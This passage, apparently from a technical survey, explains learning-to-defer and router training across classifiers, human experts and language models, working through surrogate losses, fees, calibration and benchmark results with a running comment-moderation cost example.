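With three experts, the surrogate can't always reach zero, even for a perfect router. If only the first expert is right and there are no fees, the costs are 0, 1 and 1 and the row-sum weights are 2, 1 and 1, so the two wrong experts still have positive weights. For p experts, Mao and colleagues subtract p − 2 from every weight, which here leaves 1, 0 and 0. But if the first two experts are both right, the same subtraction gives 0, 0 and −1, and the loss doesn't work with negative weights. Their realizability theorem therefore assumes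 that costs are pure errors, with no fees, and that at most one expert is right on any input. The consistency bound allows other costs, but requires the costs of any p − 1 experts to add up to at least p − 2.

Neither assumption fits the website. If the experts' mistakes are independent within each kind of comment, at least two of the three experts are right on about 96% of comments, and each of those comments violates the condition. Realizable consistency wouldn't help the site either, because the only free expert is wrong on 15.2% of comments, so no router can have zero cost. This kind of consistency matters more when each expert specializes in a separate part of the task.

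Mao and colleagues tested the new loss on such specialists by dividing the classes of four image benchmarks among three simulated experts, so that exactly one was right on each image. The new loss reached 93.34% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 92.92% for the 2023 loss, and gained between 0.2 and 0.8 percentage points on the other three benchmarks. They describe the two losses as comparable on data like this, and claim an advantage only when the class of routers being considered contains a perfect one.

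### The first test

The first test of a router trained this way was the 2023 experiment whose fees an earlier section discussed. The base classifier and the router were both ResNet-4, a very small image network, and the three experts were the larger ResNet-10, ResNet-16 and ResNet-28. Mao and colleagues averaged the combined system's accuracy over three runs:

| | Base model | One expert | Two experts | Three experts |
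|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no fees | 70.56% | 72.63% | 75.84% | 77.68% |
| CIFAR-10, with fees | 70.56% | 71.73% | 72.31% | 72.42% |
| SVHN, no fees | 91.12% | 91.85% | 92.77% | 93.30% |
| SVHN, with fees | 91.12% | 91.66% | 92.05% | 92.19% |

Accuracy rose with every added expert, which suggests that the router made use of them. The experiment doesn't establish much more, because it compares the router only with the base model. Mao and colleagues don't report the accuracy of the three experts on their own, so the results don't show whether the router beat the obvious alternative without fees, which is to send every image to the largest network. They also don't compare it with a router that defers at random, or whenever the base model has low confidence. They write that they knew of no established baselines for the two-stage setting.

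The results with fees are even harder to interpret, because accuracy leaves out the fees the router is supposed to save. On CIFAR-10, the base model had an error rate of 29.4%, and the fee for each deferral was at least 0.30. The router with three experts reduced the error rate by 1.9 percentage points, so its total cost was lower than the base model's only if it deferred less than about 6% of the images. The paper doesn't report what share it deferred.

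### Estimating each expert's errors instead

A team can avoid the surrogate by training a separate estimator for each expert. The estimator for expert j looks at the input and predicts e_j(x), the probability that the expert gets it wrong. The router adds the fee and picks the minimum:

r(x) = the j with the smallest e_j(x) + β_j

Each estimator solves an ordinary yes-or-no prediction problem. If u is the predicted probability that the expert is right, and t is 1 if it was right and 0 if not, the standard loss is −t log u − (1 − t) log(1 − u). The average loss is lowest when u is the true probability. The slope of the loss with respect to the estimator's score is u − t, which doesn't depend on any other expert.

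The cost estimates don't have to be exact. If each one is within δ of the true cost, the chosen expert costs at most 2δ more than the best expert. On ambiguous comments, the moderator costs 0.17 less than the large model, so errors of up to 0.08 in each estimate can't change the choice. On easy comments, the gap is only 0.01, so small errors can change the choice, but the wrong choice adds only 0.01 to the cost.

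The main advantage is that training doesn't depend on the fees. Suppose the moderator's fee rises from 0.20 to 0.40 because each comment now takes two minutes. On ambiguous comments, the moderator's expected cost becomes 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45, against 0.42 for the large model, so those comments immediately start going to the large model. A router trained on the old cost matrix keeps sending them to the moderator until the site retrains it, at an average extra cost of 0.003 per comment, or $60 a day on 10,000 comments.

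A surrogate-trained router can't account for the new fee by adding it to its scores, because its shares don't determine the costs. Shares of 0.29, 0.32 and 0.39 fit both the website's expected costs of 0.50, 0.42 and 0.25 and costs of 0.85, 0.81 and 0.725. If the moderator's fee rose by 0.10, the moderator would still be the best choice in the first case, at 0.35 against 0.42, but the large model would be better in the second, at 0.81 against 0.825. Soen and colleagues also point out that consistency results usually hold at one fixed cost, so a guarantee at one fee doesn't carry over to others.

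With one model and one expert, a team can still adjust how often the system defers by moving a threshold on a single score. Soen and colleagues tested several methods this way on photographs and medical images, including versions with wrong labels, rare classes or specialist experts. The 2023 surrogate did well on one set of tissue images, especially when the system deferred less than about 30% of inputs, but did very badly on skin images with a specialist expert. Routers that estimated the difference between the expert and the model were the strongest competitors to Soen and colleagues' own method, though one of them failed on the tissue images with a specialist. Moving the threshold changes the effective fee, so this is a fair test of the 2023 surrogate's flexibility but not of how well it works at the fee it was trained for.

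*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* supports separate estimates most directly. It mainly studies systems that also train a classifier, but its loss separates into independent parts when the classifier and the estimators are different networks, so a team can train the estimators afterwards without changing the objective. The paper proves a bound of the same √(2ε) form, which doesn't get worse as experts are added if the weight per expert is fixed. One experiment on Fashion-MNIST, a benchmark of small clothing pictures, copied eight specialists to make pools of 16 and 32. Copies add no information, so a good method should ignore them. Separate networks trained in two stages reached about 95.5% accuracy, against 90.4% to 91.2% for an earlier two-stage router.

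Separate estimates are also easier to maintain. To add a fourth expert, the site trains one new estimator, whereas it would have to retrain a surrogate-trained router with a fourth column. It can train each estimator on only the comments that expert has answered, provided it chose those comments at random, so it could use the moderator's 300 answers from the previous section as they are. The site can also test an estimator by checking whether the large model is right on 60% of the comments where the predicted probability is 60%.

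The surrogate accepts any cost matrix, so its weights can already reflect that a missed threat is worse than a deleted joke, or that long threads cost more to read. An estimator of error probabilities would have to predict expected costs instead, or have the fee for each comment added afterwards. The surrogate also has guarantees for limited classes of routers, while the bound for separate estimates compares a router with the best possible function. This difference matters most when the router is small. Still, separate estimates look like the better starting point for a site whose fees change often and whose moderator has labelled only a few hundred comments.

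### Deferring without training a router

Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, skip router training. They use *conformal prediction*, a method that turns an existing classifier's output into a set of plausible labels. The simplest version takes about 1,000 examples with known labels and scores each one as 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the true label. It then finds the lowest threshold that, say, 90% of these scores don't exceed. For a new input, the set contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold. If new inputs resemble the 1,000 examples, the set contains the true label at least 90% of the time.

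If the set has one label, the system accepts it. If it has several, the system picks the expert who was right most often on past cases where both the true label and the expert's answer were in the set. For a skin image that could be a mole or a melanoma, it picks the expert who is best at telling moles from melanomas, even if that expert is poor on everything else. A new expert needs only a short record of past answers.

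Bary and colleagues compared this with four learned methods, using three classifiers on each of two data sets. On CIFAR-10H, which has human labels for CIFAR-10 images, their method used 1,500 labels per expert and the learned methods used 50,000. Their method reached 99.2% to 99.5% accuracy, compared with 99.6% for the best learned method, and deferred 49% to 64% of the images, while the learned methods deferred all of them. On HAM10000, a set of skin images with simulated experts, their method used 840 labels per expert and the learned methods used 8,000. It had the highest accuracy with two of the three classifiers and deferred about a third of the images, more than the best learned method. They estimate that on CIFAR-10H the strongest learned method needs roughly 11,000 to 18,000 labels per expert to reliably outperform theirs.

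The method assumes that an expert is equally good on all inputs with the same true label, and it chooses by accuracy, using fees at most to break ties. Both are problems for the website, which has only two labels. A set with more than one label always contains both, so every deferred comment goes to the expert with the best overall record, the moderator. Even if the small model were certain about exactly the easy comments, all the technical ones would go to the moderator at an expected cost of 0.30 instead of 0.07. The average cost would be 0.127, compared with 0.081 for sending everything to the large model. The method suits tasks with many labels, where experts specialise by label and charge similar fees.

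## Training a classifier and a router together

Every method so far leaves the small model as it is. The website could instead retrain it together with the router, so that it learns to handle the comments it will keep. This helps most when the model is small or there is little data.

### One list of labels and experts

A single-stage system with K possible labels and J fixed experts chooses among K + J options. Write h(x) for the one with the highest score. Mao and colleagues define the loss on one input as

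L(x, y) = 1[h(x) ≠ y] if h(x) is a label, and c_j(x, y) if h(x) is "defer to expert j"

The website would have four options: "acceptable", "abusive", "ask the large model" and "ask the moderator". The first two are the small model's own answers.

To get a smooth surrogate for this loss, Mozannar and Sontag treated deferral as one more label and applied the logistic loss, also called cross-entropy, to the longer list. Verma and colleagues extended this to several experts. Without fees, the surrogate is

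Φ = −log q_y − Σ_j 1[expert j is right] · log q_{K+j}

where the q's are now shares over all K + J options. The first term raises the share of the correct label, and the sum raises the share of every expert that was right. The large model gets "Nice one, genius" wrong and the moderator gets it right, so this comment pulls "abusive" and "ask the moderator" towards one half each.

Now average over all inputs that look the same to the system. Label y has an average weight of η_y(x), the probability that y is correct, and expert j has an average weight of Acc_j(x), its accuracy on such inputs. The weights add up to 1 + Σ_j Acc_j(x), so the loss is lowest when

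q_y = η_y(x) / (1 + Σ_j Acc_j(x)) and q_{K+j} = Acc_j(x) / (1 + Σ_j Acc_j(x))

Every option has the same divisor, so the option most likely to be right gets the largest share. A system that reached this target would make the Bayes-optimal choice.

### When the classifier specialises

Mozannar and Sontag tested whether joint training makes a weak classifier concentrate on the right inputs, using linear models and simulated data like their two-group example. They compared it with training a classifier and a predictor of the expert's accuracy separately, then using whichever was more confident.

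The surrogate with equal weights did no better than this alternative. Its first term counts every input, including those the expert will take, so the linear classifier still tries to fit both groups. Mozannar and Sontag multiply the first term by a number α on inputs that the expert gets right. With α = 0, the classifier learns labels only from inputs that the expert gets wrong. Accuracy was then 6.4 percentage points higher than with separate training, and about the same as for a system that knew which group each input belonged to. Their proof of consistency covers only α = 1, so it does not apply to the classifier trained with α = 0.

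In an experiment on CIFAR-10, the expert was perfect on five of the ten classes and guessed on the rest. With 2,000 training images, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy and separate training reached 62.3%. Mozannar and Sontag attribute this gain to training one network instead of two. With the full training set, joint training was about one percentage point better on average. On a hate-speech task, the two methods were nearly equal, at 92.9% and 92.4%.

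### More experts, worse results

The divisor 1 + Σ_j Acc_j(x) grows with each added expert. Suppose the most likely label has a probability of 0.90, the next most likely has 0.05, and five experts are each right 80% of the time. The divisor is 1 + 5 × 0.8 = 5, so the two labels' target shares are 0.18 and 0.01, and the gap between them falls from 0.85 to 0.17. Each expert's target share is 0.16, only 0.02 below the top label's, so the system should still answer by itself.

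Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, argue that these narrow gaps cause *underfitting*, meaning that the classifier fails to learn patterns that its training data contain. They tested this on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, 120 of them dog breeds. Each simulated "dog expert" was right on 88% of the photographs of its own five breeds (85% in one part of the paper) and on 75% of other dogs, and guessed at random on everything else. No two experts had the same breeds, so each new one added some skill. The system's error rates, in per cent, were:

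| Training loss | 4 experts | 12 experts | 20 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 42.7 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
| One-vs-all | 45.8 | 57.7 | 66.6 |
| PiCCE with cross-entropy | 42.1 | 41.5 | 41.3 |
| PiCCE with one-vs-all | 42.4 | 42.5 | 42.3 |

*One-vs-all* replaces the shared list with a separate yes-or-no question for each label and each expert. PiCCE is Liu and colleagues' remedy.

The 16 extra experts cover 80 more breeds, or 8% of the photographs, and are 13 percentage points more accurate on those photographs than the existing experts. They could therefore reduce the error rate by about one point at most, but with cross-entropy the error rate rose by more than five points.

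Narrower gaps probably explain only some of the new errors. The system trained with cross-entropy deferred about 11% of the photographs throughout, close to the 12% that show dogs, so most of the new errors were probably on other photographs. On those, each expert is right about once in 1,000 tries, and the divisor stays close to 1.

The uneven weights of the photographs may explain more. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* shows that each input's influence on the scores is multiplied by 1 plus the number of experts who got it right. With 20 dog experts, a dog photograph has a weight of about 16 and any other photograph a weight of about 1. Dog photographs then account for about two-thirds of the total weight, up from a third with four experts, so the network adjusts mainly to them.

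### The fee as an earlier cause

Underfitting can also occur with a single expert who charges a fee. In 2022, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues traced this to the weights that the loss gives each label, in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. Each weight is a constant minus the cost of picking that label. With a fee β, the constant is 1 + β instead of 1, to avoid negative weights. Picking a wrong label costs 1, so each wrong label gets a weight of β instead of 0, and training pulls the classifier slightly towards all of them.

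On an input that the expert always gets wrong, the target for label y with K labels becomes (η_y + β) / (1 + Kβ). With 100 labels and a fee of 0.1, the probabilities 0.90 and 0.05 become 0.091 and 0.014, so the ratio between them falls from 18 to less than 7. Adding experts also shrinks both targets but leaves the ratio at 18. The fee's effect grows with the number of labels, so it should matter little for the website, which has only two. On CIFAR-100, Narasimhan and colleagues found that even a small network's accuracy on its own training images fell as the fee rose.

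They propose two remedies:

- Train with no fee, estimate the label probabilities and the expert's error rate, and add the fee only when comparing the two.
- Train the label scores with no fee, freeze them, and train the deferral score afterwards with the fee included.

Liu and colleagues describe a third remedy, which their group published in 2024. It still trains the classifier and router together, but uses the model's predictions from partway through training to remove the pull towards wrong labels. It doesn't help when there are many experts, because the experts' accuracies still add up when every fee is zero.

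### Rewarding one correct expert

A simple way to stop the sum from growing is to reward only the expert with the highest score, provided it was right. But this loss jumps whenever the lead passes between an expert who was right and one who was wrong. *PiCCE*, short for "Picking the Confident and Correct Expert", first drops the experts who were wrong on that input, then rewards the highest-scoring one that remains:

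Φ = −log q_y − log q_{K+j*}, where j* is the correct expert with the highest score

If every expert was wrong, the second term is zero. The lead can now change only from one correct expert to another, and their scores are equal when it does, so the loss doesn't jump.

The divisor becomes 1 plus the probability that at least one expert is right, so it never exceeds 2. If the five experts in the earlier example make independent mistakes, at least one is nearly always right, and the label targets are 0.45 and 0.025 instead of 0.18 and 0.01. On ImageNet with 20 dog experts, PiCCE also cuts the dogs' share of the total weight from two-thirds to about a fifth.

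Liu and colleagues also tested PiCCE with human annotators. On MiceBone, going from two annotators to eight raised the error rate from 15.2% to 16.7% with cross-entropy and lowered it from 15.2% to 13.4% with PiCCE. On Chaoyang, a set of colon-tissue images, they added six simulated experts to two real pathologists. The error rate rose from 1.3% to 3.4% with cross-entropy, and from 1.2% to 2.0% with PiCCE. The error rate fell only with the one-vs-all version of PiCCE, from 1.5% to 1.0%.

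The proof that PiCCE finds the best expert requires that each input has a single most accurate expert, and that adding this expert to any group of the others raises the chance that at least one of them is right by more than adding any other expert would. The second condition holds, for example, if the best expert is at least as accurate as the others on every label and the experts' mistakes are independent given the label.

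PiCCE can fail when the other experts complement each other. Suppose that, of 100 comments that look alike to the system, A is right on 60, B on 58, and C on exactly the 42 that B misses. If the system ranks B first and C second, one of them is right on every comment and outranks A, so A never gets the reward. If A is right on 38 of the comments B gets right and 22 of those C gets right, this ranking has the lowest possible PiCCE loss. Minimizing the loss would then make the system pick B, although A is slightly more accurate.

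*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* calls this effect starvation, because PiCCE lowers the score of every correct expert except the leader. A small early lead can therefore become permanent. In a simulation with a rare specialist, PiCCE never chose the specialist on inputs where another expert was also right.

### Separate scores for labels and experts

The same paper proposes a *decoupled* loss, in which labels compete only with each other and each expert has its own yes-or-no estimate:

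Φ = −log p_y − (λ/J) Σ_j [t_j log u_j + (1 − t_j) log(1 − u_j)]

The p's are probabilities over the K labels alone, u_j is the estimated probability that expert j is right, and t_j is 1 if it was right and 0 if not. λ sets the total weight given to the experts. At the minimum, p_y equals η_y and u_j equals Acc_j, so the probabilities 0.90 and 0.05 stay the same however many experts there are. Narasimhan and colleagues had already combined the two kinds of score for a single expert.

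In one test, the paper trained an image network on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts whose skills overlapped so much that extra experts added almost nothing. The system's accuracy, in per cent, was:

| | 8 experts | 32 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 91.0 | 90.8 |
| Decoupled | 91.8 | 91.9 |
| One-vs-all | 90.1 | 88.0 |
| PiCCE | 85.8 | 85.9 |
| Cross-entropy | 81.5 | 71.2 |

PiCCE was again stable as experts were added, but it was five points worse than never deferring. In the simulation with the rare specialist, the decoupled loss chose the specialist 99.4% of the time.

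The differences were smaller on less artificial data. With real human answers on CIFAR-10H, the decoupled loss reached 96.2%, and PiCCE, one-vs-all and cross-entropy reached 95.5% to 96.0%. On Covertype, a table of forest data, the system used five fixed models as experts and reached 93.4%. Its classifier alone would have reached 94.1%, so deferring reduced accuracy.

These comparisons are only partly on equal terms. Liu and colleagues compared PiCCE with cross-entropy and one-vs-all on the same networks, but left out methods that train the router after the classifier. The decoupled paper tested all the losses, including PiCCE, under a single protocol of its own, but not on the dog-expert test. It also used simulated experts designed to expose the weaknesses of the older losses.

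The decoupled loss also stops the classifier from specialising. Its label term trains the classifier in the ordinary way on every input, whatever the experts do, so in Mozannar and Sontag's two-group example a linear classifier would again try to fit both groups. The remaining advantage of joint training is that labels and experts can share one network's features. On Fashion-MNIST, sharing raised accuracy by about 0.3 to 0.5 points over separate networks. With separate networks, training in one stage instead of two changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points.

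For the website, using the decoupled loss therefore means retraining the small model as usual and estimating the accuracy of each of the other two experts. If the small model is too limited to learn technical comments alongside the rest, a loss with a low α is a better way to make it specialise, as long as the gain holds on held-out comments.

### Whether a score is a probability

A score is *calibrated* if an expert with an estimate of 0.7 is right on 70% of the inputs that get this estimate. Picking the most accurate expert requires only that the scores rank the experts correctly, but when experts charge fees, the values of the scores matter too. If the system estimated the large model's accuracy on ambiguous comments at 80% instead of the true 60%, it would calculate that model's expected cost as 0.22 instead of 0.42. It would then choose the model over the moderator, whose expected cost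 is 0.25, and add 0.17 to the expected cost of each comment.

With cross-entropy, the shares are not themselves accuracies. Verma and colleagues recover the accuracy of expert j with

Acc_j = q_{K+j} / (1 − Σ_i q_{K+i})

where the sum runs over all the experts. In the example with five experts at 0.8, each has a share of 0.16, and 0.16 / 0.20 = 0.8. Now suppose the network gives one expert a share of 0.20 and gets the other four right. The denominator drops to 0.16, so the first expert's estimate becomes 1.25, which is impossible for a probability, and the other four rise to 1.00. One small error has spoiled all five estimates.

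One-vs-all avoids both problems because each expert's estimate lies between 0 and 1 and doesn't depend on the others. But Verma and colleagues report trade-offs between the two losses, and on ImageNet one-vs-all was the least accurate. One-vs-all sums one term per expert, so in a shared network these terms may outweigh the labels as the pool grows. The decoupled loss averages the expert terms instead.

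PiCCE recovers the accuracy of only the best expert. That is enough when experts charge no fees, but to decide whether a cheaper, second-best expert is good enough, a site also needs an estimate of that expert's accuracy. The decoupled loss provides an estimate for every expert. In a test on Fashion-MNIST with five fee levels, it had the lowest average cost at each level, and the classifier's accuracy stayed between 91.5% and 92.0%.

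### Training several classifiers with the router

A team that owns several models may be able to train all of them. Liu, Regol and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification*, train T classifiers and a router on the loss

Φ = Σ_t r_t(x) · (the training loss of classifier t on x, plus a charge for its fee)

where r_t(x) is the router's probability of choosing classifier t. Each classifier thus learns mostly from the inputs it is likely to receive, which is the specialisation that the decoupled loss lacks. The training loss is a *hinge loss*, which is made of straight-line pieces. The guaranteed gap from the best possible system therefore shrinks in proportion to the remaining training loss instead of its square root. A second version of the loss handles cascades.

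The main comparison used a cascade of three language models of increasing size on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. The language models stayed frozen, and the method trained small classifiers that read each question and a model's answer and picked one of the five choices. The method's total of errors and fees per question was 0.197, compared with 0.220 for joint training with cross-entropy. TREACLE and FrugalGPT, two earlier cascade methods that train only the routing rule, had totals of 0.228 and 0.255.

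The comparison with joint cross-entropy is fairer because both methods train the classifiers and the router. But the reported error rates are all multiples of 1/123, so the test set probably had only 123 questions. If so, training with the hinge loss gave only three more correct answers than training with cross-entropy. Mozannar and Sontag's learning-to-defer baseline could use only two of the three models, and the comparisons did not include PiCCE or the decoupled loss.

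In simulations, the classifiers learned much faster than the router. Liu, Regol and colleagues therefore add a correction after training, in which the strongest classifier labels unlabelled inputs. They use a small labelled set to measure how much its labels distort the comparison between classifiers. The system changes a routing decision only if the estimated improvement is larger than its margin of error. With 1,000 labelled examples for training, another 1,000 for the correction and 20,000 unlabelled inputs, the correction fixed the routing of 10.65% of inputs and worsened it for 1.45%.

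## Routing questions among language models

A pool of language models fits the learning-to-defer framework. Each model, with its prompt and settings, is an expert. The token bill is the fee, and a grader that marks the answers supplies the error charge. Many people who build such routers optimise the sum of the fee and the error charge without using the term "learning to defer". *LLMRouter* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an open-source library of routing methods, scores a router by the quality of its answers minus λ times their cost. If a right answer has a quality of 1 and a wrong one 0, the router with the highest score also has the lowest deferral loss when the error charge is 1 and every fee is multiplied by λ.

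In some ways, language models are easier to defer to than people. They don't get tired, and a team can run all of them on every training question. But their fees depend on how long their answers turn out to be, the graders that score those answers make mistakes, and the list of available models changes almost every month.

### Fees and graders

The cost of using a model depends on the length of its answers as well as its token prices, so a team has to measure it on its own questions. Tariq and Guinan (2026), in *Routing Beyond Task Categories*, ran four models on 120 multiple-choice biology questions. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cost $2.06 per 1,000 questions and answered 56 of the 120 correctly, while Haiku 5.5 cost $0.63 and answered 71 correctly.

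Using a single average fee per model can still misestimate costs, because hard questions tend to get long answers and a router sends the hard questions to particular models. Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026) found in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* that such averages understated a router's bill by up to 15% on school mathematics problems. Tariq and Guinan used a separate average for each model and type of task.

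Another language model often grades open-ended answers, and it may not share the users' preferences. Feng and colleagues tested routers that adapt to individual users. GMTRouter ranked first when a language model played the users and judged the answers, but sixth when 15 real people compared answers over Slack. The test with real people had only 234 comparisons, so its ranking is rough, but it suggests that a team should check its judge against some real users.

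Even with a perfect grader, poorly chosen training labels can teach a router to pick the wrong model. Suppose a small model with no fee answers a question correctly 60% of the time, and a larger model with a fee of 0.02 does so 90% of the time. Their expected costs (error rate plus fee) are 0.40 and 0.12, so the router should pick the larger model. One shortcut is to run each model once, label the question with the cheapest model that got it right, and train the router to predict that label. Elbakoury and colleagues point out that the small model then gets the label 60% of the time, so a router trained on many such questions learns to pick the small model.

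The label is the hindsight oracle's choice, which depends partly on luck that no router can predict. Training on the costs themselves avoids this problem, and one run per question is enough because the recorded costs average out to 0.40 and 0.12 over many similar questions.

### Models that arrive after training

A surrogate-trained router needs retraining whenever a new model joins the pool. Jitkrittum and colleagues designed UniRoute to avoid the retraining. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* describes its main version, which works roughly like this:

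1. Sort a large set of unlabelled questions into clusters of similar ones.
2. Assign a smaller set of labelled questions to the same clusters.
3. Run each model on the labelled questions and record its error rate in each cluster. These error rates are the router's whole description of the model.
4. For a new question, find the nearest cluster and pick the model with the lowest sum of error rate and λ times the fee.

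When a new model comes out, the team repeats only the third step. Jitkrittum and colleagues used this approach to route among more than 30 models that were not part of the router's training.

On the website, the clusters could be the three kinds of comment. Suppose a vendor releases a model with a fee of 0.01 and error rates of 0.015 on easy comments, 0.05 on technical ones and 0.45 on ambiguous ones. Its expected costs are 0.025, 0.06 and 0.46. The new model becomes the best choice for technical comments, where the large model's expected cost is 0.07, and the best choices for the other two kinds stay the same. Switching saves 0.003 per comment, averaged over all comments, or $60 a day on 10,000 comments.

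Running the new model on 1,000 labelled comments would cost $20, but only about 300 of them would be technical. The standard error of the measured error rate would then be about 1.3 percentage points, more than the 0.01 advantage. The site would need several thousand labelled comments to be confident that switching is worthwhile.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RLCascadeRouter*, gave the router a written description of each model. They then replaced the three models the router used most with three it had not been trained on. The router's average score was 54.0% without retraining and 60.6% after retraining on the new pool. The retrained router also spent more than twice as much, so the lower score without retraining partly reflects lower spending.

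### Collapse onto one model

A router has *collapsed* when it always picks the same expert. In their 2026 paper on imbalanced experts, Cortes and colleagues argue that this can happen when one expert has the lowest cost on most training inputs, much as an ordinary classifier may ignore a class with few training examples.

Their test used questions from the high-school mathematics and world history parts of MMLU. The experts were three versions of Qwen 2.5, an open family of models, with 7 billion, 1.5 billion and 0.5 billion parameters. The router was a very small version of DeBERTa, a model that reads text but doesn't write it, trained on 4,000 questions and tested on 2,000. The cost was 1 for a wrong answer plus the fee. In one setting there were no fees, and in the other the fees were 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1, from the largest model to the smallest. Cortes and colleagues report the average deferral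 loss over five runs and the share of questions that each model received:

| Setting | Router | Deferral loss | 7B | 1.5B | 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fees | Hindsight oracle | not given | 82.2% | 12.8% | 5.0% |
| No fees | Standard surrogate | 0.438 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| No fees | MILD | 0.425 | 83.3% | 10.4% | 6.2% |
| With fees | Hindsight oracle | not given | 31.2% | 12.0% | 56.8% |
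| With fees | Standard surrogate | 0.928 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| With fees | MILD | 0.813 | 17.9% | 8.3% | 73.8% |

The standard surrogate is Mao and colleagues' 2023 loss. It collapsed onto the largest model without fees and onto the smallest model with them.

MILD changes the surrogate in two ways. It uses the row-sum weights from the section on training a router, and it gives each expert its own margin ρ_k:

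Φ = Σ_k w_k · log Σ_j exp((s_j − s_k) / ρ_k)

s_k is the router's score for expert k, and w_k is that expert's weight. If every margin is 1, this is the ordinary logistic surrogate. With a larger margin, expert k's score must lead by more before its term becomes small, and the gradient that raises s_k is weaker. In the theory, each margin is proportional to the cube root of the number of training examples assigned to that expert, adjusted for the size of the inputs. The expert that is best most often therefore gets the largest margin, which makes the router less likely to send it every question.

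When fees were included, row-sum weights with equal margins gave a loss of 0.884. The margins from the theory lowered it to 0.822, and further tuning lowered it to 0.813. In these results, changing the margins reduced the loss more than changing the weights did.

Cortes and colleagues also added 20% random noise to the cost matrix. The standard surrogate's loss rose from 0.928 to 1.054, while MILD's rose from 0.813 to 0.826. Random noise tends to average out over 4,000 questions, though, and the test doesn't cover errors that shift the costs in one direction, such as those of a grader that consistently favours long answers.

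Unequal margins can also make the router choose the wrong expert. Suppose two experts have average weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on some kind of question, so the first has the lower expected cost, and their margins are 2 and 1. When their scores are equal, training pushes up the first expert's score in proportion to 0.6/2 = 0.3 and the second's in proportion to 0.4/1 = 0.4, so it settles with the second expert ahead. Cortes and colleagues state a consistency bound for any positive margins, but this example contradicts it when the margins differ. The margins are better understood as a deliberate bias towards experts that the router would otherwise rarely choose. This bias helps if the router is wrong to overlook them, but it does harm if the expert the router usually chooses is the best one.

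### Whether the collapse was a mistake

The oracle's shares are a poor target for a router, because the oracle picks after seeing which answers were right. Without fees, it sends 17.8% of the questions to the smaller models because the largest model got those wrong. A router sees only the question, and the largest model may be the most likely to be right on every question, in which case the router should send it everything. MILD's shares are close to the oracle's, but it may still have sent the wrong questions to each model. Its loss without fees was only 0.013 lower than the standard surrogate's, and both losses varied by about 0.08 between runs.

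When fees are charged, the largest model costs 0.9 more than the smallest, so it is worth using only on questions where it is at least 90 percentage points more likely to be right. A router reading the question will rarely find such a case, because the largest model gets only about 56% of questions right. The middle model has to be at least 50 points more likely to be right than the smallest. Sending everything to the smallest model may have been close to the best policy.

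The losses with fees are also inconsistent. The standard surrogate sent every question to the smallest model, so its loss of 0.928 is that model's loss. The oracle lowers this loss by 0.5 on each question where it picks the middle model and by 0.1 where it picks the largest. The total reduction is 0.12 × 0.5 + 0.312 × 0.1 = 0.091, so the oracle's loss is about 0.837. No router can have a lower loss than the oracle on the same questions, but MILD's reported loss is 0.813.

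The shares of questions that MILD moved to larger models set a stricter limit. Even if all of those questions went from wrong to right, the loss would fall by 0.179 × 0.1 + 0.083 × 0.5 = 0.059, to 0.869.

The paper's appendix confirms the cost formula and the 2,000 test questions, so neither explains the gap. It might arise because different routers were tested on different questions. The loss of the router that always picked the smallest model varied by 0.030 between runs, which could happen only if the questions or the model's answers changed. The figures without fees also imply that all three models fail on about 26% of the questions, whereas the figures with fees imply about 40%. The two MMLU subjects have fewer than 600 questions between them, so the 6,000 training and test questions can't all be different ones from those subjects.

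The published figures don't resolve the discrepancy, so the size of MILD's advantage here is unknown. If both routers received the same questions, the advantage is at most about half of what the paper reports. The paper's image experiments are better evidence for the method.

### Early routers and their savings

Other groups built language-model routers without using the deferral literature. FrugalGPT, which Chen, Zaharia and Zou published in 2023, popularised the cascade, in which a small trained model scores each answer and the system tries another model if the score is too low. Hybrid LLM (2024) routes each question by predicting whether a cheap model's answer will be as good as an expensive one's. RouteLLM (2024) learns to make a similar choice from people's preferences between pairs of answers. There was no standard way to compare such systems, so Hu, Bieker and colleagues released *RouterBench*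 (2024), a set of more than 405,000 recorded results from a range of models.

FrugalGPT's headline saving was up to 98%, and RouteLLM's was more than half. These numbers say little about which router is better, because the saving depends heavily on the models and their prices. Suppose a router sends a share φ of the questions to an expensive model and the rest to a cheap one, and the expensive model costs ρ times as much. Elbakoury and colleagues show that the bill is then smaller than the expensive model's by a factor of

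ρ / (φρ + 1 − φ)

For the same router with φ = 5%, this is about 11 if the expensive model costs 25 times as much as the cheaper one, and about 4 if it costs 5 times as much.

The result also depends on answer length. With φ = 2% and ρ = 25, the formula gives a factor of about 17. But if those 2% of questions use 100 times as many tokens as the others, the factor is only about 1.5, because the long answers account for most of the cost with or without a router.

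The quality bar matters just as much. A router that keeps 95% of the score of a model with 99% accuracy may be right only 94% of the time, which is almost six times as many errors. Elbakoury and colleagues also collected results that vary widely with the models and tasks. When Hybrid LLM sent 40% of the questions to the cheaper model, quality didn't fall for one pair of models but fell by 10.3% for another pair with a wider gap in ability. At one operating point, RouteLLM cut costs by a factor of 3.66 on one benchmark and 1.41 on another. Some papers count the calls a router avoids instead of the money it saves.

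Huang and colleagues ran several of the older methods on one pool of 13 models. FrugalGPT cost 124.31 in total, less than 1% below the 124.81 for GPT-5 alone, but its average score was 1.2 points higher. Hybrid LLM scored exactly the same as GPT-5 on all ten benchmarks and cost slightly more, so it apparently sent every question to GPT-5.

### Results on shared benchmarks

*LLMRouterBench* (2026) made it easier to compare routers on equal terms, with over 400,000 results from 33 models on 21 data sets. Most of the routers it tested performed about equally well, and several recent ones, including commercial products, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. All performed far worse than the hindsight oracle, mainly because they failed to pick a capable model when only a few could answer the question.

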